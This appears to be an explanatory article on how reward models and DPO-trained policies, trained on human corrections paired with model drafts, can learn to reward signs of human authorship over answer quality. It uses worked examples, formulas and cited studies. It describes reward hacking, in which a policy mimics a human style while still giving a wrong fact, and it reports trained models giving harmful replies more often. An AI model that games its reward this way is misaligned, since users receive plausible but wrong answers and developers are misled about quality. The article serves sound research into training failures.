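# The human-detector problem: why models trained on mixed human and model-written responses learn to tell them apart

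## What the problem is and where it arises in training

The human-detector problem is a possible failure in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on a mixture of answers written by models and by people. If the people's answers score higher, a model can do well in training by recognising human writing, even though the developers wanted it to recognise good writing. The name is informal and its first use is unknown, but researchers discuss the same concern under broader terms such as reward hacking.

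A user asks, for example, how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The model drafts a cheerful answer with a heading, five bullet points and a wrong figure of two weeks. The developer pays a contractor to fix such drafts, and the contractor writes two plain sentences that give the figure as three or four days. Both answers go into the training set, with the contractor's correctly labeled as better. The developer then does the same for ten thousand other prompts.

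A model could learn several different rules from those ten thousand labels. "Prefer the better answer" and "prefer the human's answer" both fit every label, and "prefer the answer without the bullet points" fits nearly all of them. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the first two, because the contractor's version is always both the better one and the human one. They give different results only on other kinds of comparisons. The authorship rule gives no preference between two drafts from the same model, even when only one has the right figure, and it favors a careless human answer over a careful model answer.

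*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) presents a benchmark of 4,729 judgements about which of two passages is better written. One of the systems tested on it was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and the passage it rated more human was counted as its choice. Pangram agreed with the quality labels 100% of the time when each pair had one human and one AI passage, but only 47.3% of the time when people had written both and 48.4% when models had written both, which is about chance. A test using only the mixed pairs would therefore have made an AI detector look like a perfect judge of writing quality.

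### The training methods involved

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example answers and adjusts the model to make each token in them more probable, given the tokens before it. SFT needs only good examples, with no bad ones for contrast.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Usually, people judge the answers but don't write them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, 17 models wrote the answers, and three to five annotators per example recorded which of two they preferred and how strongly. Source cues are any features of a text that reveal who or what wrote it. A model trained on this dataset could use them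 at most to identify which of the 17 models wrote an answer.

A reward model learns from preference pairs to give any single answer a score. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a predicted probability that the chosen answer wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of five gives 99.3%. Training pushes these predictions towards the recorded verdicts, and any feature that widens the lead can help, whether it is accuracy or the absence of bullet points. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number. That number does not show whether one of these qualities or something else raised the score.

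The policy is the model that writes the answers, and it is the one the developer ultimately wants to improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes, the reward model scores, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It works on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, as measured against a frozen copy of the policy. The quantity that takes the place of the score is

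β log( probability under the policy ÷ probability under the frozen copy )

where β is a constant that the developer sets. Writer and scorer are then the same model, so if a human detector forms under DPO, it forms inside the policy.

Text is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Models differ in their writing patterns, and Lambert reports that training is more robust when the preference data comes from a model closely related to the one being trained. Meta followed that logic in the work described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained its reward model on all the preference data it had, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, which were closer to what the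 model was then writing. Human corrections, in which a person replaces or edits a model's answer, depart from this practice because the rejected draft is always on-policy and the chosen rewrite is always off-policy.

### Where human text enters the data

Models generated most of the data Meta used to post-train Llama 3, including many of the SFT targets. Human writing still gets into post-training data in several ways.

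- Demonstrations are full answers that people write for SFT. According to Lambert, early recipes leaned heavily on them. By Llama 3 they had shrunk to "small amounts of human-curated data", and human annotations made up 2.4% of its multilingual SFT set. Lambert adds that the on-policy concern does not carry over to this stage, since developers apply it to a model with no chat training yet and the loss contains no rejected answer.
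- Full rewrites are the rice case. They are an ordinary commercial product: Fast Company Middle East lists corrections to an AI's current best attempts among the things that training firms supply, next to rubrics and prompts with ideal answers. Some of the people who do such work are professional writers. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes job advertisements that seek journalists and editors, both to judge chatbot answers and to write original text.
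- Small edits leave part of the draft standing. Chakrabarty and colleagues worked with a collection called LAMP, for which professional writers polished 1,282 AI paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, at about eight edits per passage. Meta asked its annotators to improve the answer they had just chosen, which gave some prompts a three-way ranking: edited, then chosen, then rejected. Authorship can settle the upper comparison in that ranking wherever a person did the editing. It is no help with the lower one, where models wrote both answers.
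- Critiques put human judgement into the data without necessarily putting human prose into the answer. Meta's annotators had the option of giving the model feedback and letting it revise its own response. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) builds on comments about particular stretches of an answer. Pairing each original with its final revision, 277 pairs in all, improved the model a good deal; adding the intermediate versions, for 1,303 pairs, brought only a small and statistically insignificant gain.
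- Reference answers are human texts that already exist, such as forum posts or published stories, and that a developer drops into the "chosen" slot opposite a model's attempt at the same task. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this with Reddit. They took pairs of posts in which one ranked above the other, kept the better post, and replaced the worse one with a sample from a language model that they had tuned to imitate the better ones.

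With rewrites, edits and reference answers, often nobody compares the two texts. The human's version is labeled "chosen" because a human wrote it, so the label records authorship, and quality is only inferred from that. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built about 30,000 preference pairs for fiction by having a language model rewrite parts of human stories and marking the original as better each time. They used 20 samples to check the assumption that the original is better, which may well be sound.

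### Separability, incentive and dependence

If a classifier can tell human answers from model answers, the two sources differ enough to be told apart. But training may not encourage a reward model to learn that difference, and even if it does, the trained model's behaviour may not depend on it. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the reward model has become a human detector.

Separability is a property of the texts, so a researcher can measure it with a discriminator, a classifier that predicts which of two sources a text came from, without using the policy or the reward model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *More is Less*, in a related setting where models wrote all the answers. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, and the smaller model they were about to train wrote the rejected ones. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, scored the chosen answers close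 to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0, with hardly any overlap. As in a set of corrections, the preferred answer always came from the same source.

Recognising a response's source helps a model in training only if the source predicts the label. If the contractor's rewrites had lost half of their comparisons, they would have been just as recognisable, but recognising them would not have helped predict the label. When source and label coincide, a source cue becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues saw what looks like a model using such a shortcut. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o's answers were "chosen", but fell slowly when both answers came from the model itself and a separate reward model chose between them.

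The closest published observation for human text comes from Xia and colleagues, who report that in their early experiments, training a reward model directly on human stories against AI stories often led to "rapid convergence and suboptimal performance". They attribute this to a large gap in quality together with surface differences between the two sources. Either could be enough to explain the rapid convergence, but only surface differences would make the model a human detector. If the human stories were far better, a reward model that judged only quality could also rank the pairs easily, and its loss would fall just as fast. Xia and colleagues give no figures that separate the two effects, so a fast-falling loss is a reason to investigate further but only weak evidence of a human detector.

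A reward model's dependence on signs of human authorship matters once the model is in use, because by then it is usually scoring only model-written text. Meta, for example, used its reward model to pick the best of some 10 to 30 answers that one policy had written to the same prompt. A reward model that had learned only to spot human authorship would rank those answers by how human they sound.

The cleanest test of dependence would hold quality fixed and vary the source, but little of the evidence comes from such tests. Askell and colleagues used their Reddit pairs, in which human text was always labelled good and model text always bad, as a warm-up stage before a reward model's main training. Compared with a warm-up on pairs of human posts, this helped significantly on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, and somewhat on a summarisation task. On a set of ethics questions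 the effect was mixed. Askell and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the tasks contain different amounts of model text. Every wrong answer in HellaSwag comes from a model, the summarisation data contains many model-written summaries, and the ethics questions contain no model text. A human detector would produce this pattern, so the gain on HellaSwag may owe little to better judgement.

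The reward models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on LAMP show that the same corrections can produce different rules. Two of them learned from the same 1,000 edited paragraphs, with the edited version always marked as better. One started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the other from ModernBERT-Large, a much smaller network. On held-out comparisons from the same collection, they scored 71.7% and 71.2%. On pairs of passages by human writers, the Llama model scored 35.6% and the ModernBERT model 67.0%, a difference that the held-out scores did not predict. The Llama model learned neither of the two rules in pure form. A pure human detector should score near 50% on such pairs, as Pangram did.

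Wang and colleagues found a large change in behaviour, but its cause is less clear. When they put 100 harmful requests to each trained model, Llama-3.1-8B gave fully harmful replies to 56% after training on the GPT-4o pairs and to 16% after training on pairs of its own answers. In a separate experiment with general-purpose prompts, the same two ways of building pairs produced models that tied on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained on GPT-4o pairs for safety had learned superficial cues. Yet when they evened out length, formatting and relevance in turn in a similar mixed-source dataset, the rate of harmful replies never fell by much, and it rose from 51% to 60% after the formatting change, so if there is a cue, it is none of the obvious ones. The two training sets also differed in how they were labelled, because GPT-4o's answers were preferred by default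 while a reward model judged the others. When that reward model chose from a pool of answers by eleven models, the rate was 30%. This fits the idea that the fixed link between source and label causes much of the increase in harmful replies, but the way the reward model scores safety could also explain it.

Models can also favor model-written text, even without human corrections. *ReMoDetect* (2024) reports that existing reward models score text from preference-trained language models above human text, so reliably that the scores can be used to detect AI text. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the mixed human and AI pairs without any special training, it chose the human passage only 7.5% of the time. A developer who adds human corrections is therefore probably not starting from a neutral judge. To find out what the corrections did, the developer would have to measure the model's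 preference for either source before and after training.

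## How human-written and model-written answers differ

The contractor's answer about rice has no bullet points, a cue that is easy to spot and remove. Most cues to an answer's source are less visible, and a classifier can combine many of them. Few researchers have compared human corrections with the drafts they replaced, so most measurements come from related settings, such as models continuing a published text or comparisons between different models' answers.

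In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) used the data most like real fine-tuning data. They took 10,000 coding answers from the forum StackExchange and 1,000 general answers from LIMA, a curated collection, and had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions. GPT-3.5's answers were usually formal, with bullet points and transitional words. The human answers ranged from formal to chatty and had no consistent formatting. One measure of vocabulary, the number of different words as a share of all words, had a standard deviation of 22.3 across the human coding answers and 7.8 across GPT-3.5's. The figures were much closer on LIMA, at 19.5 and 16.4, because its compilers aimed for a consistent style. An answer far outside the model's narrow range is therefore probably human, but one inside it could be from either source.

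### Words and grammar

The most careful study of style is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024). They split English texts of many kinds, from academic articles to film scripts, into chunks of about 500 words. They gave a model the first chunk, had it write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested each Llama both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to carry out requests. All six models gave usable output for 8,290 texts.

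GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Novelists use such words too, but GPT-4o also used them in news and academic prose, where people rarely use them.

Phrasing and vocabulary also differ. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in its model-written corpus and 870 times in its human one, and finds that people use a larger vocabulary overall. In the largest group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, models scored about twice as high as people on lexical diversity (191 against 97), but this measures variety within a single text rather than across a corpus. The two results are compatible because a model can use many different words within each answer and still use much the same ones in every answer.

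Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences begins "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It turned verbs and adjectives into nouns, as in "development" or "robustness", 2.1 times as often. Some habits vary by model family, so a rule learned from one model's drafts may fail on another's. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people do, while all the Llama models did so more often.

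Using only 66 such features, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) identified which of seven sources wrote a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. Accuracy was typically 93–98% when distinguishing one model's text from human text.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models contain half as many pronouns as essays people write on their own, because arguments from personal experience disappear. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, professional writers working with Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) agreed on seven kinds of fault in AI paragraphs, including clichés and needless explanation. Because these faults are also cues that a model wrote the text, a writer hired to fix them will remove those cues too.

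### Formatting, length and errors

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an answer they could destroy before its source became unrecognisable. They used five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no human text. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more, then repeated the training and testing with altered answers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

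| What the classifier received | Correct source |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Only the formatting, with all words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

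A classifier can identify the source of about three in four answers from headings, bold text and lists alone, but removing this formatting from the full text barely lowers its accuracy. It can also still identify models after paraphrasing or translation has replaced nearly all the original wording, so it must be relying partly on what the models choose to say. Openings are especially informative. Given only the first token of an answer, the classifier was right about half the time, because GPT-4o often began with "Certainly" and Claude with a reference to the user's text.

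Punctuation can also identify a model's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), leading models had to name the lab behind a text and explain their answer. They cited GPT's curly quotation marks, Gemini's mixture of curly and straight ones, and the spaces Claude puts around its dashes. A contractor probably types straight quotation marks into a web form, so a single character might separate human from model responses in some datasets.

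Asking a model to write differently makes its text only slightly harder to identify. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to keep to one paragraph of at most 100 words, classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. A request for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) finds that reviews by six models still form separate clusters when each model imitates particular people.

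Length is the simplest cue, and models don't always control it well. In a 2026 test of AI detectors, the research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the length requested. A classifier will use such a difference if the training data contains one. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, describes a case where short texts were more often machine-written. The detector wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts. After retraining on data with more closely matched lengths, it flagged 13.2%, so about half of the original errors had apparently come from relying on length.

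Spelling mistakes work differently because they are rare. Suppose that 10% of contractors' answers contain a typo and 0.1% of the model's do. A typo then multiplies the odds of human authorship by 100, but a clean answer is almost no evidence, because 90% of the human answers are clean too. The same asymmetry holds for any rare cue, such as a swear word or a link to an obscure website. Proofreading the corrections would easily remove the typos.

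### Probability and the best possible discriminator

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the text's average surprise per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. Model-written text tends to have low perplexity, and some detectors rely on this. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses perplexity together with "burstiness", which is how much the surprise varies within a text. Li and colleagues found that perplexity, like vocabulary, varied more among human answers than among model-written ones. On the LIMA questions, the standard deviation of perplexity was 8.0 for human answers and 3.6 for GPT-3.5's.

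Perplexity alone is a crude test. "Keep it in the refrigerator" is unsurprising whoever wrote it, so its low perplexity says little about its source. What matters is whether a person would have been more or less likely than the model to write those words. Let p_human(y) be the probability that the human source writes the answer y to a given prompt, and p_model(y) the probability that the model does. If half the answers come from each source, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person wrote y:

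D(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_model(y))

No discriminator can do better than this on average. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has a formula for p_human, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of answers from each source learns to approximate it.

Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that a person wrote the answer, and the logarithm of those odds is a difference:

log-odds = ln p_human(y) − ln p_model(y)

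The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-odds are a sum as well:

log-odds = sum over all tokens of ln( p_human(token) / p_model(token) )

Each token adds or subtracts a little evidence that a person wrote the answer, measured in nats (natural-log units). Suppose the tokens of a human answer contribute 0.05 nats each on average, meaning that a person was typically about 5% more likely than the model to choose them. That difference is too small to notice in a single word. Ten such tokens add up to half a nat, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, but 200 add up to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

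The sum is exact, but real tokens are neither independent nor equally informative. Once an answer has three bullet points, both sources would probably write a fourth, so the fourth adds almost no evidence. The last syllables of a long word add none either. GPT-4o uses "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, so a single occurrence adds about 5 nats of evidence for GPT-4o, as much as a hundred tokens at 0.05 nats each. Two answers of the same length can therefore contain very different amounts of evidence.

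Measured accuracy rises with length, as the sum predicts. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained classifiers on scientific text cut to different lengths and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one (0.5 is guessing). At 25 characters (about five words), the scores were between 0.84 and 0.87. By 200 characters, all were above 0.99. The scores at 25 characters are higher than a steady 0.05 nats per token would produce, so the evidence in that dataset was stronger than in the worked example, at least at the start of a text.

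The formula also has to change when the sources contribute unequal numbers of examples. Human annotations make up 2.4% of Meta's multilingual data for Llama 3, so the log-odds that a person wrote a given example start at −3.7. At 0.05 nats per token, it takes about 75 tokens to reach even odds, and a longer answer can easily provide enough evidence to pass that point.

### Why post-training widens the gap

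Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from the web and books, pushes p_model towards p_human. If the two matched exactly, every token would contribute zero and D would be 0.5 for every answer. Post-training has other aims, such as helpful answers and high reward, and these aims don't keep the model's writing close to human writing.

Reinhart and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but the tuned models did not. The 70-billion-parameter models were no more human in style than the 8-billion-parameter ones. A linear classifier could tell the base models' text from human text about 75% of the time, and it did far better on the tuned models' text. Sun and colleagues could tell the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart 96.8% of the time.

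Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, followed an older model, Llama-7B, through the stages of training. On general instructions, the AUROC of a detector called Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.68 for the base model to 0.80 after SFT and 0.91 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the AUROC of another detector, GPTZero, rose from 0.59 to 0.70 to 0.81. Asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model wrote one short sentence, while the final model wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. The share of distinct word sequences in the outputs fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Longer answers give a detector more tokens to draw evidence from, and repetition makes the model's remaining habits easier to learn.

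This evidence comes from only 100 texts of each kind, and the human texts were biomedical answers, while the model was answering general questions. The difference in subject can't by itself explain the rise, though, because every stage used the same human texts. The pattern didn't hold on StackExchange questions, where Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 and GPTZero's rose after SFT and then dropped back. One possible reason is that base models have their own giveaways. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, a Llama base model wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document. Post-training may remove such faults while adding the smoother habits of a chatbot.

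Models learn some of those habits from other models' answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the SFT examples used to train Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following model. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier could tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one base model on answers from different models, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

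Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit further. If β is the weight of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal result has a known form:

p_tuned(y) is proportional to p_start(y) × exp( reward(y) / β )

If two answers were equally likely at the start, and one scores 0.2 points higher because it ends with a neat summary, then with β at 0.1 that answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical optimum, but the example shows how a mild preference in the reward can become a strong habit in the policy, and so a strong cue to the source. It is uncertain which habits arose this way in GPT-4o or Llama 3 because, as Reinhart and colleagues note, the developers have not published enough about their tuning.

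Contractors usually correct drafts from a model that has already had some post-training, so the drafts differ more from the contractors' own style than a base model's drafts would.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, people who used chatbots a lot were among the best detectors of model-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five such people misjudged only one of 300 articles, while people who rarely used chatbots did poorly but were still confident. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, describes a test on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres in which the accuracy of detection software varied widely. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector based on the older language model RoBERTa wrongly flagged 30%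 to 78% of human text.

By late 2026 general-purpose models had caught up with the best specialised detectors. Desai and colleagues gave them one text at a time and simply asked them to judge it, with no special training. On about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose quickly, from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability. A more capable model is therefore probably better able to find source cues in its training data, if training rewards using them.

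Short texts are still hard to classify, for the reason given in the worked example. In its account of the same 2025 test, Chicago Booth says that all three commercial tools were less accurate on texts under 50 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) adds that the scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter, so more of them cross any fixed threshold by chance. The contractor's two sentences about rice would be too short for any general detector to classify reliably.

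When a person and a model have both worked on a text, it is less clear which label it should get, and the evidence of who wrote it is harder to read. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested scientific abstracts from 2013–2015, before chatbots existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After Gemini 3 Flash polished them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used only interpretable language features to separate model-modified scientific text from the originals and reached an AUROC of just 0.65. Both studies tested human text revised by a model. Corrections, in which a person revises model text, need separate evidence.

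Detection fails most on unfamiliar text. Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts, some of which GPT-3.5 had written, and the classifiers trained on text from Llama base models did no better than guessing. Epoch AI gave three frontier models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, but almost none of the texts written from a plain prompt. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of texts from eight other labs.

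### Why one training set is easier

A reward model has a much simpler task than a commercial detector because it only needs to separate the sources in its own dataset, perhaps forty contractors and one version of one model, all answering the same kinds of prompt. It can rely on cues that would be useless elsewhere, such as a phrase from the contractors' style guide. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the detectors that scored highest on familiar data had fitted patterns peculiar to that data. Relying on such patterns is a defect in a detector sold to schools, but it lowers the training loss just as well as a general rule would.

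Preference pairs make the task even easier, because exactly one of the two answers is human. The log-odds that answer A is the human one then equal A's individual log-odds minus B's. At 0.05 nats per token, two ten-token answers give one nat of evidence, or odds of 2.7 to 1, while a single answer gives half a nat, or 1.6 to 1. Two 200-token answers give 20 nats, or odds of several hundred million to one. The Bradley–Terry model also subtracts one score from another, so a reward model could represent this comparison without any design change.

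A school also needs a detector that almost never accuses an innocent student, whereas training reinforces any cue that is right more often than not. A cue that identifies the human answer in 60% of pairs would be useless as evidence of cheating, but it lowers the loss from the first batch if the human answer is always labelled "chosen".

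## How a reward model comes to score who wrote the answer

Training adjusts a reward model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. For one preference pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score. If both answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two.

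### A reward model with two weights

Suppose a reward model can use only two facts about an answer: how good it is and whether a person wrote it.

r = a × quality + b × human

"Human" is 1 for a contractor's rewrite and 0 for a model's draft. Training sets the weights a and b, and the developer wants a to be large and b to be zero. If the contractor's answer about rice is one point better than the draft, it scores a + b higher, and the loss is the same however that sum is divided between a and b.

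Over ten thousand pairs, the two weights behave differently. The quality difference varies, because some rewrites fix a serious error and others hardly improve the draft. The difference in "human" is 1 every time. With a set to zero, the average loss depends on b as follows:

| b | Human answer wins every pair | Human answer wins 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
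| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

If the human answer wins every pair, a larger b always lowers the loss, whatever the value of a. Even with a at −3, which favors worse answers, the reward model's loss on the rice pair is close to zero once b reaches 13. In practice, b doesn't grow that far, because training stops first or a penalty on large weights limits it.

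As b grows, it also slows the learning of a. Each pair changes a weight in proportion to the difference in that weight's feature, multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome. That probability falls from 50% at the start to 0.7% once the chosen answer leads by five points. By then, the reward model learns almost nothing about mistakes from a pair in which the contractor fixed a dangerous one.

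In the last column of the table, annotators prefer the human answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Raising b improves the fit on those 900 pairs and worsens it on the other 100. If the model ignores quality, the loss is lowest where σ(b) = 0.9, so b settles at ln 9, or about 2.2. At that value, the 100 pairs that the draft won push b down as hard as the other 900 push it up, and they account for most of the remaining loss. If those drafts won because they were better, raising a would lower the loss further.

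When both answers come from the same source, as the lower two answers in Meta's three-way rankings did, "human" cancels out and the lead is a times the difference in quality. The model can lower the loss only by learning a. If one draft is a point better than another and wins 80% of the time, the best value of a for those pairs is ln 4, or about 1.4. But same-source pairs don't reduce b, so a reward model trained on both kinds of pair can learn to judge drafts well and still give any human answer a large bonus.

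### When every candidate comes from the policy

When a reward model scores only the policy's own answers, "human" is 0 for every candidate, so b has no effect. The ranking is sound if a is large enough. If a stayed near zero, all the candidates score about the same, and picking the highest-scoring of 30 is close to picking at random.

A real reward model has no switch for authorship. It has to infer the source from cues, and a policy's answers differ in how many human cues they contain. A more realistic version of the score is therefore

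r = a × quality + b × looks human

where "looks human" can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 5, and that the policy writes two new answers about rice. One has a heading and five bullet points and gives the right figure of three or four days. Its quality is 1 and it looks human to a degree of 0.1, so it scores 1.0. The other consists of two plain sentences and gives the wrong figure of two weeks. Its quality is 0, but it looks human to a degree of 0.4, so it scores 2.0 and wins. A model wrote both answers and neither looks very human, but the small difference in style outweighs the error.

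Reinforcement learning would enlarge this effect. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other's by e^10, or about 22,000, if training reaches its theoretical optimum. In the contractors' data, plain sentences usually came with a figure that someone had checked. The policy would learn to write plain sentences, but it could do so without checking the storage time, which could still be wrong.

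The harm from b depends on how much the candidates vary in style and in quality. If the policy's answers all look equally machine-written, the second term is nearly constant and the ranking depends on quality. But answers that are about equally good and vary in style will be ranked by style. A large b is therefore most harmful when the policy can write in many styles, or when the prompts are so easy that nearly every answer is right.

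### Shortcuts in DPO

DPO uses the same loss, with the policy's own log-ratio in place of r.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that would minimise this loss exactly. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, then

p_tuned(y) is proportional to p_start(y) × ( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )^(1/β)

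The ideal result of RLHF has the same form, with exp(reward/β) as the multiplier. DPO therefore behaves as if the reward were ln p_chosen(y) − ln p_rejected(y). When people wrote every chosen answer and the model wrote every rejected one, this reward equals ln p_human(y) − ln p_model(y), which is the log-odds that a person wrote the answer. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs has the same loss and therefore the same optimum, so the best possible reward model on such data is also the best possible human detector.

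That score can still track quality fairly well. Contractors give the right storage time more often than the model does, so a correct time raises the log-odds that a human wrote the answer, as does a lack of bullet points. The reward model weights each feature by how well it separates the two sources, whether or not the feature improves the answer.

The constant β determines how far the policy moves from the frozen copy. If β is 1 and the rejected drafts come from the frozen copy, p_start and p_rejected cancel, and the policy ends up writing exactly as the contractors do, including their typos. Developers often set β nearer to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose that contractors begin 2% of their answers with the words "Short answer", that the model begins 1% that way, and that the sources are otherwise identical. At the optimum, the policy would begin 92% of its answers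 with those words. Real training stops well short of this, and the assumption of independent draws fails when a contractor edits a draft instead of writing a new answer.

What a policy learns early in training therefore matters too. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. For this policy, DPO amounts to fitting weights to the differences between chosen and rejected answers, as in the example with a and b. Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it makes an answer better and spurious if it only tends to accompany the label. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses this analysis to explain how DPO learns style, and summarises it as two routes by which a spurious feature gains weight.

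One way this happens is through average differences between the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the frozen copy, so it favors neither answer in a pair more than the copy does, and every pair counts equally in the first update. That update changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. If 80% of the rejected drafts have bullet points and 10% of the chosen rewrites do, the first update makes bullet points less likely, before the policy has learned to tell which answers needed a rewrite.

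A reward model can also learn to score authorship because it correlates with real quality, even when human and model answers win equally often. Suppose they do, but human answers win by two points of quality and model answers by only one. A weight of 2 on quality and −1 on "human" then gives every winner the same lead of 3 points in the reward score, and the loss favours equal leads. The result is a penalty on human text, even though human answers won half the comparisons, and by the larger margin. Correlation can push the weight on "human" in either direction.

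Moya and colleagues solved for the point at which the weights stop moving, using an approximation that holds while the leads are small. For two features, their solution becomes

weight on "human" = (2/β) × ( Q·m_h − C·m_q ) / ( Q·H − C² )

Here m_h and m_q are the average differences in "human" and in quality between chosen and rejected answers, H and Q are the average squared differences, and C is the average product of the two differences. The term with m_h is the difference in averages, and the term with C in the numerator is the correlation.

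In a set of corrections where the human answer always wins, the difference in "human" is always 1, so m_h and H are both 1 and C equals m_q. The formula then gives "human" a weight of 2/β. The matching formula for quality, with H·m_q − C·m_h in the numerator, gives a weight of zero. This holds however much better the corrections are, provided the improvement varies from pair to pair. The weights are only approximate, because they produce a lead of 2, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. With the exact loss, the weight on "human" would keep growing, as it did in the table.

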